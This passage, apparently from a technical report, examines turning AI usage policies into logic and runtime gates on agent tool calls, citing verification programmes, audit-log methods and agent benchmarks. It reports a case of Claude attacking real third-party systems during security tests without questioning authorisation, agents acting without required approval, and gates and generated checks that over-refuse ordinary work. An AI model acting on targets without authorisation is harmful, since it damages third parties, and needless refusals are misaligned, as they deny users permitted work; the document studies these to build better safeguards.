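Deployers can also make a fact available to a program. If the insurer's software returns the reviewer's name and the time of the review as a tool result, the check can use these details, which only the insurer had before. This matters when a gate on an AI agent accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

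### Taking the user's word

When a fact is missing, the easiest option is to ask the user. An attacker can type "I run this site" as easily as the owner can, so the answer does little to distinguish them. The answer still has some value, because a user who lies leaves a record the developer can act on later.

Statements that count against the user deserve more weight, since people rarely claim falsely to be criminals except in fiction or jokes. Anthropic applies this idea in its verification programme for security work, which prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent" however well the customer has been vetted. An encoder can therefore treat a user's statement as establishing a bad purpose but not a good one.

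Honest users can be wrong too. An engineer may believe that the company owns a server when it belongs to a supplier, or that a manager's approval covers a system that another department controls. A program that checks only for signs of lying would miss both mistakes.

### Verification programmes

A developer can instead vet users in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards for approved applicants at three levels. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, and Red Team Access covers exploit development and authorised penetration tests. Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government.

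Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access and has no recognised accreditation must also show:

- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications;
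- a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

This is good evidence of who the applicants are and what work they do, but much weaker evidence about the particular system they will test next month. In-house red teams (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. They confirm this when they apply, so for later tests they are only promising to get authorisation. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, and states that approval does not authorise activity outside systems that the member owns or has explicit permission to test.

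Membership therefore establishes the atom `verified_tester` but not the atom `authorised`. A developer that wants to get from one to the other can write the step as a defeasible rule:

```
VOUCH     verified_tester, says_authorised ⇒ authorised
OBJECT    owner_objects ⇒ ¬authorised

OBJECT > VOUCH
```

Under VOUCH, the program accepts a verified tester's word that the owner agreed. If the owner complains, OBJECT overrides VOUCH. A stranger's word triggers neither rule, so the program cannot establish that the stranger is authorised. Writing the step down lets a lawyer or an auditor see what the developer accepts as proof and argue that VOUCH should also require a signed letter.

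Credentials can be false in several ways. The issuer can make a mistake. OpenAI, for example, found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and asked their owners to reapply. A thief can also take over a verified account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes how OpenAI combines a government ID check with a physical security key, which makes it harder for anyone else to use the account. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Neither measure stops verified people from misusing their own access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identification measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

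The absence of a credential proves even less about whether a test is authorised. A shop owner who has never heard of these programmes is still allowed to test the shop's own website. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those organisations may pass the capabilities on. Anthropic's caution is a judgment about risk and doesn't settle whether the owner has permitted a given test.

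The programme and the policy also permit different things. Anthropic's exemption for security testing appears to cover a company that launches a denial-of-service attack on its own server to see whether the server withstands the traffic, but the Cyber Verification Program prohibits denial-of-service attacks at every level. An encoder who used programme membership as a proxy for the exemption would get this case wrong.

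### Attestations and records

An attestation is a formal statement that somebody takes responsibility for. Anthropic relies on attestations for facts about a customer's internal practices, such as whether the customer runs background checks on staff with Red Team Access. If a security firm wants to use Claude on its clients' systems, a named company officer has to sign off.

The same method could cover human review of high-risk recommendations. An insurer could attest that a qualified person reviews every refused claim. This is more reliable than an anonymous user's statement, because the insurer could lose its contract and a court could hold it to the attestation. But the attestation describes a general procedure, while the atom is about whether someone reviewed a particular claim. Even with a good procedure, a busy reviewer may approve forty refusals without opening the files. A log of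 who opened which file, for how long, and what they changed would be better evidence, although it can't show that the reviewer was paying attention.

Records across many sessions are most useful for establishing a user's purpose. A single request for an enthusiastic restaurant review is probably innocent. If the same account requests 300 reviews of different restaurants, each in a different customer's voice, it is probably producing fake reviews, which Anthropic forbids. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, influence operations and fraud. A check that examines one message at a time would have trouble recognising an influence operation.

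Patterns can mislead as well. A researcher studying fake reviews may generate hundreds of them, and a careful fraudster can spread the work across several accounts or companies' models. The records may also not exist. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, but it exempts some organisations. By default, it also requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review, so most Bedrock customers can't join for now.

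### How accurately models judge single conditions

Where the evidence is text, a developer will usually have a language model decide whether the atom is true. The model's accuracy is harder to measure than agreement between judges, because somebody has to know the right answer. But disagreement puts a lower limit on the error rate. If three judges answer yes or no and are not unanimous, at least one of them is wrong. Berlin and Swanda's three models split on 8.4% of non-violent crime cases, and their three people split on 30.1%. If each case has a right answer, the models were wrong at least 2.8% of the time on average, and the people at least 10%. The real rates could be higher, since judges can agree on a wrong answer.

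Wang and colleagues had an answer key for their non-disclosure agreements, so Claude's 83% on that task directly measures its accuracy. The task is probably harder than deciding a typical atom, because it has three possible answers and a strict standard for what counts as settled. Liao and colleagues found that models judge a rule differently when given it alongside many others, which is a reason to ask about one atom at a time.

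These results all concern questions that a careful reader could answer from the text. Suppose 70% of the users who say they own a server really do. A model that understands these claims perfectly and accepts them all will be right about ownership 70% of the time. Improving on that would require outside evidence, because better reading comprehension wouldn't help.

Models can also fail to notice that a condition is in doubt. SecurityWeek reports on one of four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests. The model treated its targets as part of the sanctioned exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1%. It never questioned whether it had authorisation. Anthropic says this behaviour has shifted considerably in the models it has trained since. Developers should still be wary of letting an agent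 decide whether the owner agreed, because it may never consider the question.

### How errors combine

Most verdicts depend on several atoms, so errors accumulate. As an illustration, suppose a rule has three atoms, a model judges each correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are correct is:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95  =  0.857,  or about 86%
```

With ten atoms, the chance of getting them all right falls to 60%. To get all three atoms right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 98.3% accurate on each.

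Errors are rarely independent. A user who invents a story about owning a shop will probably also invent the authorisation, so one lie can make several atoms wrong. If each of the three atoms is 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is between 85% and 95%, however the errors are related. Assuming independence gives about 86%, which is close to the worst case. But related errors are harder to catch, because the false answers support each other.

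A wrong atom doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. For example, Anthropic's exemption for lawful security work applies if any one of its three grounds holds. If a stranger meets none of them, a mistake on any one is enough to grant the exemption. With the same 95% accuracy and independent errors, the program wrongly exempts 14% of such strangers. If someone meets exactly one ground, the program wrongly refuses the exemption only when it misses that ground and judges the other two correctly, which happens 4.5% of the time.

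If an exemption instead required all three conditions, these figures would be reversed. The program would wrongly refuse 14% of the people who meet every condition and wrongly exempt 4.5% of those who fail exactly one. A drafter who adds an alternative ground to an exemption therefore also gives dishonest users another chance to be wrongly exempted. For a dangerous activity, the developer could demand stronger evidence for each ground.

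### When violations are rare

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Another illustration: one request in 10,000 breaks the policy, the check detects 99% of violations, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests. In a million requests:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 99 |
| Innocent requests | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Only 99 of roughly 1,099 flags, about 9%, are real violations. If the developer suspended every flagged account, about ten innocent users would lose access for each guilty one. At these rates, a flag is enough reason to review an account but not to penalize its user.

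Catching all 100 violations instead of 99 would leave the share of flags that are correct at 9%. Reducing false alarms matters much more, but the developer would have to cut their rate to about 0.01% before half the flags were correct. A second check on the flagged requests would clear all but one of the thousand innocent ones if its errors were independent of the first check's. However, two models that read the same misleading message are unlikely to err independently. Looking up a credential or asking the deployer for a record would come closer to independence, because it brings in new evidence.

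The share of flags that are correct also depends on which requests the developer checks. Among requests for working exploit code, one in 100 might be a violation. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 91% of flags would be correct. This is a reason to concentrate checks on a few risky activities, as both companies do with their cybersecurity safeguards.

### Auditing an incomplete log

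Hospitals faced the problem of missing facts long before AI developers did. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) studied HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Their algorithm, reduce, marks every atom as true, false or unknown. It decides as much of the policy as it can from the log and returns a formula containing only the undecided part. When more information arrives, the algorithm runs again on that formula.

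One of their examples is a rule that a records department must answer a patient's request for information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. If an auditor runs the algorithm on day 7, it finds the request and no reply, so it carries the duty forward to the next run. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The next run confirms that Bob sent it and that it arrived within 30 days. A person must still decide whether the message contained her medical record, and whether it was infeasible to reply on day 3 and on day 7.

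Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that the shorter formula gives the same result as the original policy on every possible extension of the log. They also proved that the algorithm never leaves a person to decide something that can already be determined from the log.

How much remains for people to decide depends on the law. HIPAA has 84 clauses on disclosing health information, and their formal version contains 881 atoms. Of these, 578 were classed as subjective, meaning that a person has to decide them, such as whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious. One estimate is that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would let a program decide 402 of the 578, leaving 176, or a fifth of all 881 atoms. A program could then decide every atom in 17 clauses, at least half of the atoms in another 53, and none in six.

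The estimate seems plausible, but some of the gain comes from trusting information that somebody else supplies. In one example from Garg and colleagues, the sender labels each message with its purpose and the kinds of information it contains. A program can read those labels instantly, but they note that the labels may not match the message. A deployer that labelled its requests "authorised security testing" would help an automatic check in the same way, but that label could also be wrong.

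Later work built on this method. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) describes an implementation of the algorithm that ran fast enough for practical use on simulated hospital logs. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, check a system while it runs. They note that this saves time and memory, but that existing techniques restrict which policies a program can check. Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021), in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, instead infer a policy from the log and have a person confirm it. Confirmation is essential because a log full of unnoticed violations would otherwise produce a policy that permits them.

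The same approach fits Anthropic's security clause. Suppose a penetration tester asks Claude to examine a client's website. The records show that the tester neither owns nor operates it and that the client has no bug bounty programme:

```
exemption    lawful and (owns_or_operates or authorised
                         or in_bounty_scope)
known        owns_or_operates = false
             in_bounty_scope = false
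remaining    lawful and authorised
```

A reviewer now only has to find out whether the client authorised the test and whether it is lawful, instead of reading the whole policy. DDL on its own would treat missing information about authorisation as a failed condition and withhold the exemption. A developer could keep DDL and still detect the gap by running the rules twice, once assuming the client authorised the test and once assuming it did not. If the verdicts match, nobody needs to look for the missing fact.

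Garg and colleagues designed their algorithm for audits after the fact. They show that it can also monitor a system live, but only if the policy contains no subjective conditions or future duties and the program has the complete past log. Usage policies contain many subjective conditions and future duties. An auditor can spend a week finding out whether Bob could have replied sooner, but the penetration tester is waiting for an answer in the chat. The developer has to decide whether to hold the request until someone confirms the authorisation or allow it and check afterwards.

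## Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

A developer that wants to hold an agent's action until it has been checked can use a runtime gate. The gate is an ordinary program between the model and its tools, so the model can propose a tool call but can't carry one out. Suppose an airline's support agent is about to cancel a booking:

1. The model proposes the call `cancel_reservation` with a booking number.
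2. The gate looks up the facts it has recorded, such as the fare, the time of booking and whether the customer agreed.
3. It applies the rules for that tool.
4. It passes the call to the booking system, or blocks it and returns an error that names the rule.

After a block, the model can try again in a way that follows the rule, for example by first asking the customer to confirm.

### What a gate can enforce

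A program that only watches and blocks can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, these rules must be safety properties. Roughly, this means that the sequence of actions is enough to show whether a run complies, and that nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run. When a run breaks such a rule, there is a first bad step, and the monitor can stop the run just before it. A rule that something must eventually happen has no first bad step, because the required act could always come later.

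A ban on deleting customer records is a safety property. Each violation starts with a particular tool call, and the gate can refuse that call.

A gate can also enforce a duty that comes before another act, by banning the later act until the duty is fulfilled. For example, the gate can hold back a letter refusing an insurance claim until the insurer's records show the human review that Anthropic requires. This doesn't make anyone do the review, and if nobody does, the claimant is left waiting.

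With other duties, there is no later action for the gate to block until the duty is done. For example, an agent that has deleted a record and must now notify the customer might just stop working. A deadline lets the gate report that the notice is overdue, but the gate can't prevent the breach, because the deadline passes whatever it blocks. A more powerful monitor could insert actions of its own, such as sending a standard notice. That only works for duties that need no judgment, which rules out the insurance review.

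A gate can often get an agent to take a required step by withholding something it needs for its task until it does. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested this on a group of agents that look up drug labels in a US government database. The rules required approval before each agent session's first lookup. Without a gate, the agents made 40 lookups without approval in 15 trials. When a gate was added, it blocked 40 attempts, each time returning an error message with instructions to register for approval. The agents registered, tried again and still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. Under a similar rule for a coding agent, the gate blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines have gone without a security scan.

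An agent can't violate a permission, so a gate doesn't enforce permissions. They matter because they lift bans, and because every gate needs a default for calls that no rule mentions. If the default is to allow, a call needs only a weak permission, meaning that no rule forbids it, but if the default is to block, it needs a strong permission, meaning that a rule explicitly allows it.

### Compiling a policy into a gate

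A company with dozens of tools may prefer to generate the gate's rules from its written policy rather than write them by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does this in four passes.

In the first pass, PARSE, a program splits the policy into clauses. EXTRACT is the only pass that uses a language model, in this case an open model with 26 billion parameters. The model can only fill in the form "block this tool when this condition holds", and it must choose the condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" in an airline's policy, it produced this rule:

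```
type         FORBIDDEN
condition    cabin_is_basic_economy
tool         update_reservation_flights
```

RESOLVE, an ordinary program, checks whether each candidate rule can work. Here it confirms that the tool exists and takes a booking number, which the condition needs. The model's output varies from run to run, so the compiler extracts the rules five times and keeps only those that appear in a majority of runs. MATERIALIZE then writes the final rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

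NOMOS has two types of rule. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact is missing, a FORBIDDEN rule lets the call through, but a PRECONDITION rule blocks it. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the customer has agreed, this has no effect unless the customer has said so in a message.

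### The login rule that blocked login

Many of the model's candidate rules could not have worked. For example, a retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login, so the agent could not have served any customers. RESOLVE fixed the rule by removing those two tools from it.

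Yu and colleagues counted five kinds of structural defect:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Needs information that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool could ever satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
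| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After the compiler also merged duplicates and dropped candidates that lost the vote, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. To see what the checks contributed, the researchers switched them all off and compiled a separate batch of candidates. This produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not work, and five retail rules, three of which could not work.

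A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. It wrote a login rule for the airline agent, which has no login tool, and the rule would have blocked all 14 of the agent's tools.

The checks only compare each rule with the list of tools, without interpreting the policy, much as an encoder can list atoms that no rule or source of facts can make true. They therefore run quickly and use little compute, but they can't detect a working rule that has the wrong meaning. They also examine one rule at a time, so two rules can pass and still block each other.

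One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when a request is appropriate. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over old conversations in which an agent completed its task without a gate. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations, so the program flagged it. This method needs no new test cases, but it requires records of an agent that mostly did the right thing.

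The replay did not flag the basic economy rule, which also turned out to be wrong. The airline lets these passengers upgrade their cabin as long as they keep the same flights, and the agent uses the same tool for both kinds of change. A closer audit found four calls of this kind that the rule would have wrongly blocked. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Palumbo and colleagues encoded the same airline policy and got this clause right by adding a condition. In simplified form:

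```
Deny(a) :- changes_booking(a), basic_economy(a), changes_flights(a).
```

In DDL, an encoder could keep the simple ban and rank a permission to upgrade above it.

### Fewer violations, and some legitimate work refused

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations with the separate hand-written set of rules, to avoid grading the gate with its own, and counted only calls that change something, such as a booking or an order.

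The most common violation was making a change without the customer's confirmation, but the policy is somewhat ambiguous about what counts as confirmation. A customer's "yes" to a list of three changes could confirm all of them or only the next one. The table gives the share of calls that broke the policy under each reading.

| | Calls carried out | One "yes" per change | One "yes" for the whole list |
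|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The reduction is large on either reading, although the choice of reading roughly halves the violation rate without a gate.

These rates cover only the clauses encoded for the measurement. An audit found that the hand-written retail rules had missed some improper refunds and some exchanges of an item for itself. When the researchers added rules for these to the measurement, the violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate had no such rules. These cases account for 21 of the 40 violations that remained with the gate. A gate doesn't flag clauses that the compiler missed, so somebody has to check coverage separately.

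The gate refused 226 attempted calls, and the airline agent carried out far fewer calls with it, but completed more tasks (47.6%, compared with 39.2% without the gate). A forbidden change usually leaves the booking in the wrong state, so the agent would have failed those tasks anyway. The improvement is statistically clear only when the agent has to succeed in two, three or four trials of the same task. The retail agent's results showed no clear change.

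The agent in these tests was a fairly small model. Palumbo and colleagues ran the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using their own rules. Their gate blocked 93 calls in 600 airline trials, compared with 226 in 250 for the smaller model. The comparison is rough because the rules differ, but it suggests that stronger models need a gate less often. The gate still blocked calls in about one airline trial in nine, and average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

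A gate can also stop legitimate work. In one airline conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's booking call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because it treated the confirmation as already used. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that a retry may differ from what the customer approved, but in this case the customer lost the booking because of a technical fault.

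Enforcing rules hindered the agent much more in some office tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a page of rules for each of its four settings. To protect against instructions planted in documents or messages, one recurring rule allowed the agent to act only on recipients, links and other targets that the user had named. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was trying to mislead it.

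| Setting | No gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace (email, files, calendar) | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The differences for travel and banking could be due to chance. In Slack, users often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link the user never named. A rule that checks who named the link can't distinguish the colleague's link from a malicious one. Companies should test a gate on ordinary work before they deploy it, because the same kind of rule can do little harm in one product and severely disrupt another.

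### Where language models stay in the decision

NOMOS makes no model calls once its rules are in place, and a decision takes a few microseconds. Other systems use a language model for part of the decision. *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for groups of agents that checks the messages between them as well as their actions. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's reasoning as the agent produces it, and holds back any call that would change something until the checks are done. In the table, FORGE is the gate that Palumbo and colleagues built.

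| System | Rule language | Who checks the translation | Part a language model plays in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | two rule types and a fixed list of conditions | a program tests whether each rule can work | none |
| FORGE | Datalog, a relative of Prolog | the developers look for missing and unsupported rules | none, unless a rule calls a model |
| QuadSentinel | propositional logic | an expert, optionally | judges the conditions and gives the verdict |
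| interwhen | Python, Z3 or Lean code | a person reviews the specification, and Lean can prove that the code matches it | extracts facts from the agent's text |

FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so rules can depend on the order of events. For example, a rule can allow a coding agent to publish its work only if a security scan has passed since the last edit. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the rules forbid will run, provided that every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the rules.

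A FORGE rule can also use a language model to check a condition that is hard to define. In one demonstration, a manager's assistant asked a personal assistant when an employee, Alex, was free. The rule forbade giving reasons for being unavailable. The first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with Alex's parents, so the model flagged it and the gate blocked it. The second answer gave only the times. The logic still determines the verdict, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model's reading of the answer.

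QuadSentinel depends on models much more heavily. A rule against publishing secrets takes this form:

```
¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content)
```

GPT-4o-mini checks whether each condition is true. If the rule is broken, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to block the action in a separate step called the referee, where it weighs the violation against a running score of how risky the agent has seemed. The stronger GPT-4o reviews any decision to block.

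Yang and colleagues tested the system on harmful tasks and harmless variants of them, with Reddit's user rules as the policy. It blocked 85% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones. With a single referee and no second review, it blocked every harmful task but also 34% of the harmless ones. Since the logic was the same in both versions, much of the system's accuracy seems to come from the models' judgment. An auditor could see which rule an action broke, but if the system allowed the action anyway, the auditor would have to rely on the referee's explanation of why.

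Bhat and colleagues use logic to reduce the amount of translation that a person has to check. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a formal specification of the policy, a program that checks it, and a proof in Lean that the program matches the specification. A person then only needs to compare the specification with the policy. Most of the problems of interpretation remain in that comparison, because Lean can't determine whether "or" in the specification is the right reading of the English.

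Their results also show how much a written policy can leave out. On telecoms tasks from τ²-bench, a small model scored 32% without checks and 42% with checks derived from the policy. The researchers then studied some of the agent's failures and added further checks, which raised the score to 71%. Checks based on the user's request then raised it to 88%. One of the added checks required the agent to add exactly 2 GB of data, whereas the policy allowed any amount up to 2 GB. Adding such checks is a sensible way to improve a company's own support agent, but in a usage policy it would mean enforcing a rule that customers had never seen or agreed to.

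Vague policies caused the opposite problem by making the generated checks too cautious. On a safety benchmark, one of the failures to avoid was calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information". The agent's safety score rose from 49% to 58% with the checks, but the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

### How much deontic logic the gates use

None of these four systems has deontic operators or a superiority relation. Their rules are mainly bans and conditions that must hold before an act, which is roughly what one would expect of a gate given Schneider's result.

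Only FORGE has explicit permissions. Its rules can conclude `Allow` or `Deny`, and the company chooses a default for when they conclude neither. NOMOS turns permissions into bans. For example, the airline's policy lists several grounds on which a customer can cancel, such as having booked within the last 24 hours, and the compiler produced a ban on cancelling when none of them applies. This avoids the mistake in the complaint-closing example, where a model wrote the permissions but left out the ban. However, the compiler could also derive a ban from a permission that was never meant to be exclusive.

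FORGE has one fixed priority, which is that `Deny` always beats `Allow`. An exception therefore can't override a ban from outside, and the encoder has to put it inside the ban, like `not exempt` in the 1986 style. OpenAI's clauses on national security work could become:

```
Deny(a) :- national_security(a), not approved(a).
Deny(a) :- mass_domestic_surveillance(a).
```

If the default is to allow, this blocks the same acts as the earlier DDL version with three ranked rules. That is probably good enough for a policy with few exceptions. But to add an exemption, a lawyer has to find and edit every ban it affects, whereas in DDL the lawyer can add one new rule and list the bans it outranks.

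NOMOS has no priorities among its rules. If two rules require an order to be in contradictory states before the agent may use the same tool, the gate removes that tool from both rules, so neither guards it, much as two unranked rules in DDL cancel each other out. A safer gate would block the tool until somebody resolved the conflict.

None of the systems has a special way to express duties that arise from a breach. A gate that works perfectly would not need them for the acts it controls, because it would have stopped the breach. But gates can fail. FORGE, for example, can't see actions that bypass the channels it monitors, and any gate can act on a false fact. If an agent does delete a record, a company could use a FORGE rule to press for the notice:

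```
Deny(a) :- changes_data(a), deleted(r), not notified(r),
           not sends_notice(a).
```

This rule blocks all other changes until the customer has been told. Without the last condition, it could block the notice too, just as the login rule blocked login. The rule doesn't record whether the deletion was a breach, so a deletion the customer asked for would also trigger it.

Some recent systems use deontic vocabulary but little deontic logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five "obligations", but each requires approval before a risky act such as a deletion or a payment, so in deontic terms they are prohibitions on acting without approval. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a ledger that links each proposed action to an active obligation, supporting evidence and a remaining budget. The obligation helps justify allowing the action.

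*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to deontic logic, with separate permissions and obligations. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's computers, but doing so creates a duty to notify the head of information security. The gate allows the installation and returns the duty to the agent along with the tool's result. According to the paper, no known enforcement engine in commercial use can do this, and two widely used policy languages, Rego and Cedar, cannot express an obligation. The agent still has to send the notice itself, and the duty follows from a permitted act rather than a breach.

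*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses full DDL to encode laws for robots. So DDL can be connected to a system that plans actions, although a robot planner differs in many ways from a gate on a language model's tool calls.

### From customer service to usage policies

The airline and retail policies are much narrower than a developer's usage policy. They govern a few dozen operations in one company's systems, and the gate can check most of their conditions in a database, such as whether a fare is basic economy or an order has been delivered. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover every use of a general-purpose model, and many of their conditions concern a user's purpose or another person's consent, which booking systems don't record.

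Even simple conditions about what a user wants were hard to test in code. In the AgentDojo experiments, one NOMOS rule required that the user had asked for a change. The gate tested this by looking for words such as "update" and "pay" in the user's messages. When a user asked the agent to "add" an event to a calendar, the gate found none of the words on its list and refused. In another case, it let through an unwanted calendar event because the user had asked for something else, an email. A usage policy would need tests for much harder conditions, such as whether a user is trying to intimidate someone.

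Many clauses in a usage policy also concern what a model writes. NOMOS controls only tool calls, so it could stop an agent from posting a fake review but not from writing one for the user to post. Checking text against these clauses usually requires a model that can interpret its meaning.

Who would run the gate depends on who operates the tools. When a company builds an agent on a developer's API, the company's own software usually carries out the tool calls. Anthropic or OpenAI could put a gate on the tools they operate, but an insurer that builds an agent on their APIs would have to install one on its own payment system.

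Anthropic's high-risk requirements are the best candidates for such a gate, because many of them attach a condition to a specific act. An insurer could block every refusal letter that has no logged review, though the gate couldn't verify that the review was meaningful. Anthropic's rule on speed and force limits for machines already requires something very similar to a gate, because the limits must hold whatever Claude outputs.

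## Logic compared with a model that reads the policy

A gate on tool calls can't check policy clauses about conversations. For these, a developer can put the policy and the conversation in a language model's prompt and ask whether the user has broken a rule. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt. It is much simpler than encoding the rules because it needs no atoms, priorities or solver, and after each revision the developer only has to paste in the new text.

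Encoding a policy in logic is worth the extra work only if it has some advantage over a model that reads the policy. It might produce more correct verdicts, give the same verdict every time, show the reasons for each verdict, or expose contradictions before they affect a user.

### Direct answers and generated programs

For *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) collected 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and tested models on 251 of the hardest. Each task supplies the rules, the facts of a case and a question, such as how much tax a person owes. The models either answered directly or wrote the rules and facts as a Prolog program, which a solver then ran. Some of the prompts asking for a program included worked examples.

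The table gives results for two models, with 28 to 80 cases of each kind. For fees and tax amounts, the score is the percentage of answers within a dollar of the correct amount. For the other tasks, it is macro-F1, which gives both possible answers equal weight regardless of how often each occurs.

| | o3: direct | o3: program | o3: program with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5: direct | Claude: program | Claude: program with examples |
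|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Tax amounts | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Tax, yes or no | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Housing law | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

Neither method was better on every task. Programs written with the help of worked examples gave far better results on airline fees, but both models did best on yes-or-no tax questions when they answered directly. The airline's rules are the same in every case, so a worked example probably gave the models much of the encoding. Without examples, o3 did worse when it wrote programs than when it answered directly.

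Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score of 70.0 runs from 53 to 86. Its direct score of 7.2 on immigration appeals is far worse than guessing, which may be partly because of how the hard cases were chosen or because the scoring program couldn't read some answers.

Programs more often gave no answer because they did not run, while direct answers were more often wrong. The benchmark counts both as errors. A developer might prefer a missing answer to a wrong one, since the developer can send the unanswered case to a person.

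Dou and colleagues also looked at cases where OpenAI's models failed on every attempt when using programs. On housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. On tax amounts, the most common cause was a misstated fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status. Running the program can't correct either mistake.

DeonticBench also requires the model to encode the rules again for every case. A company would more likely encode its usage policy once, have someone check the result, and reuse it. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how well models translate rules into logic case by case, and provides less evidence about how well logic works once the translation is right.

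### Letting the model search the rules

A model can search the policy for relevant passages instead of reading it all at once. In *DAR*, a follow-up from June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put the statute in a file and let models search it with ordinary command-line tools and run Python for the arithmetic. On the hard tax amounts, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%.

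Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, fell from 34% to 11% on the same questions, and every open model dropped to nearly zero on airline fees. Some used about four times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the stronger models. Each task had a ten-minute limit, so some of these failures may have happened because the model ran out of time.

GPT-5.2 scored 20.7% on the hard tax amounts in the original benchmark when it answered directly, compared with 30% in the follow-up. That set has 35 questions, so gaps of ten points are weak evidence of a real difference.

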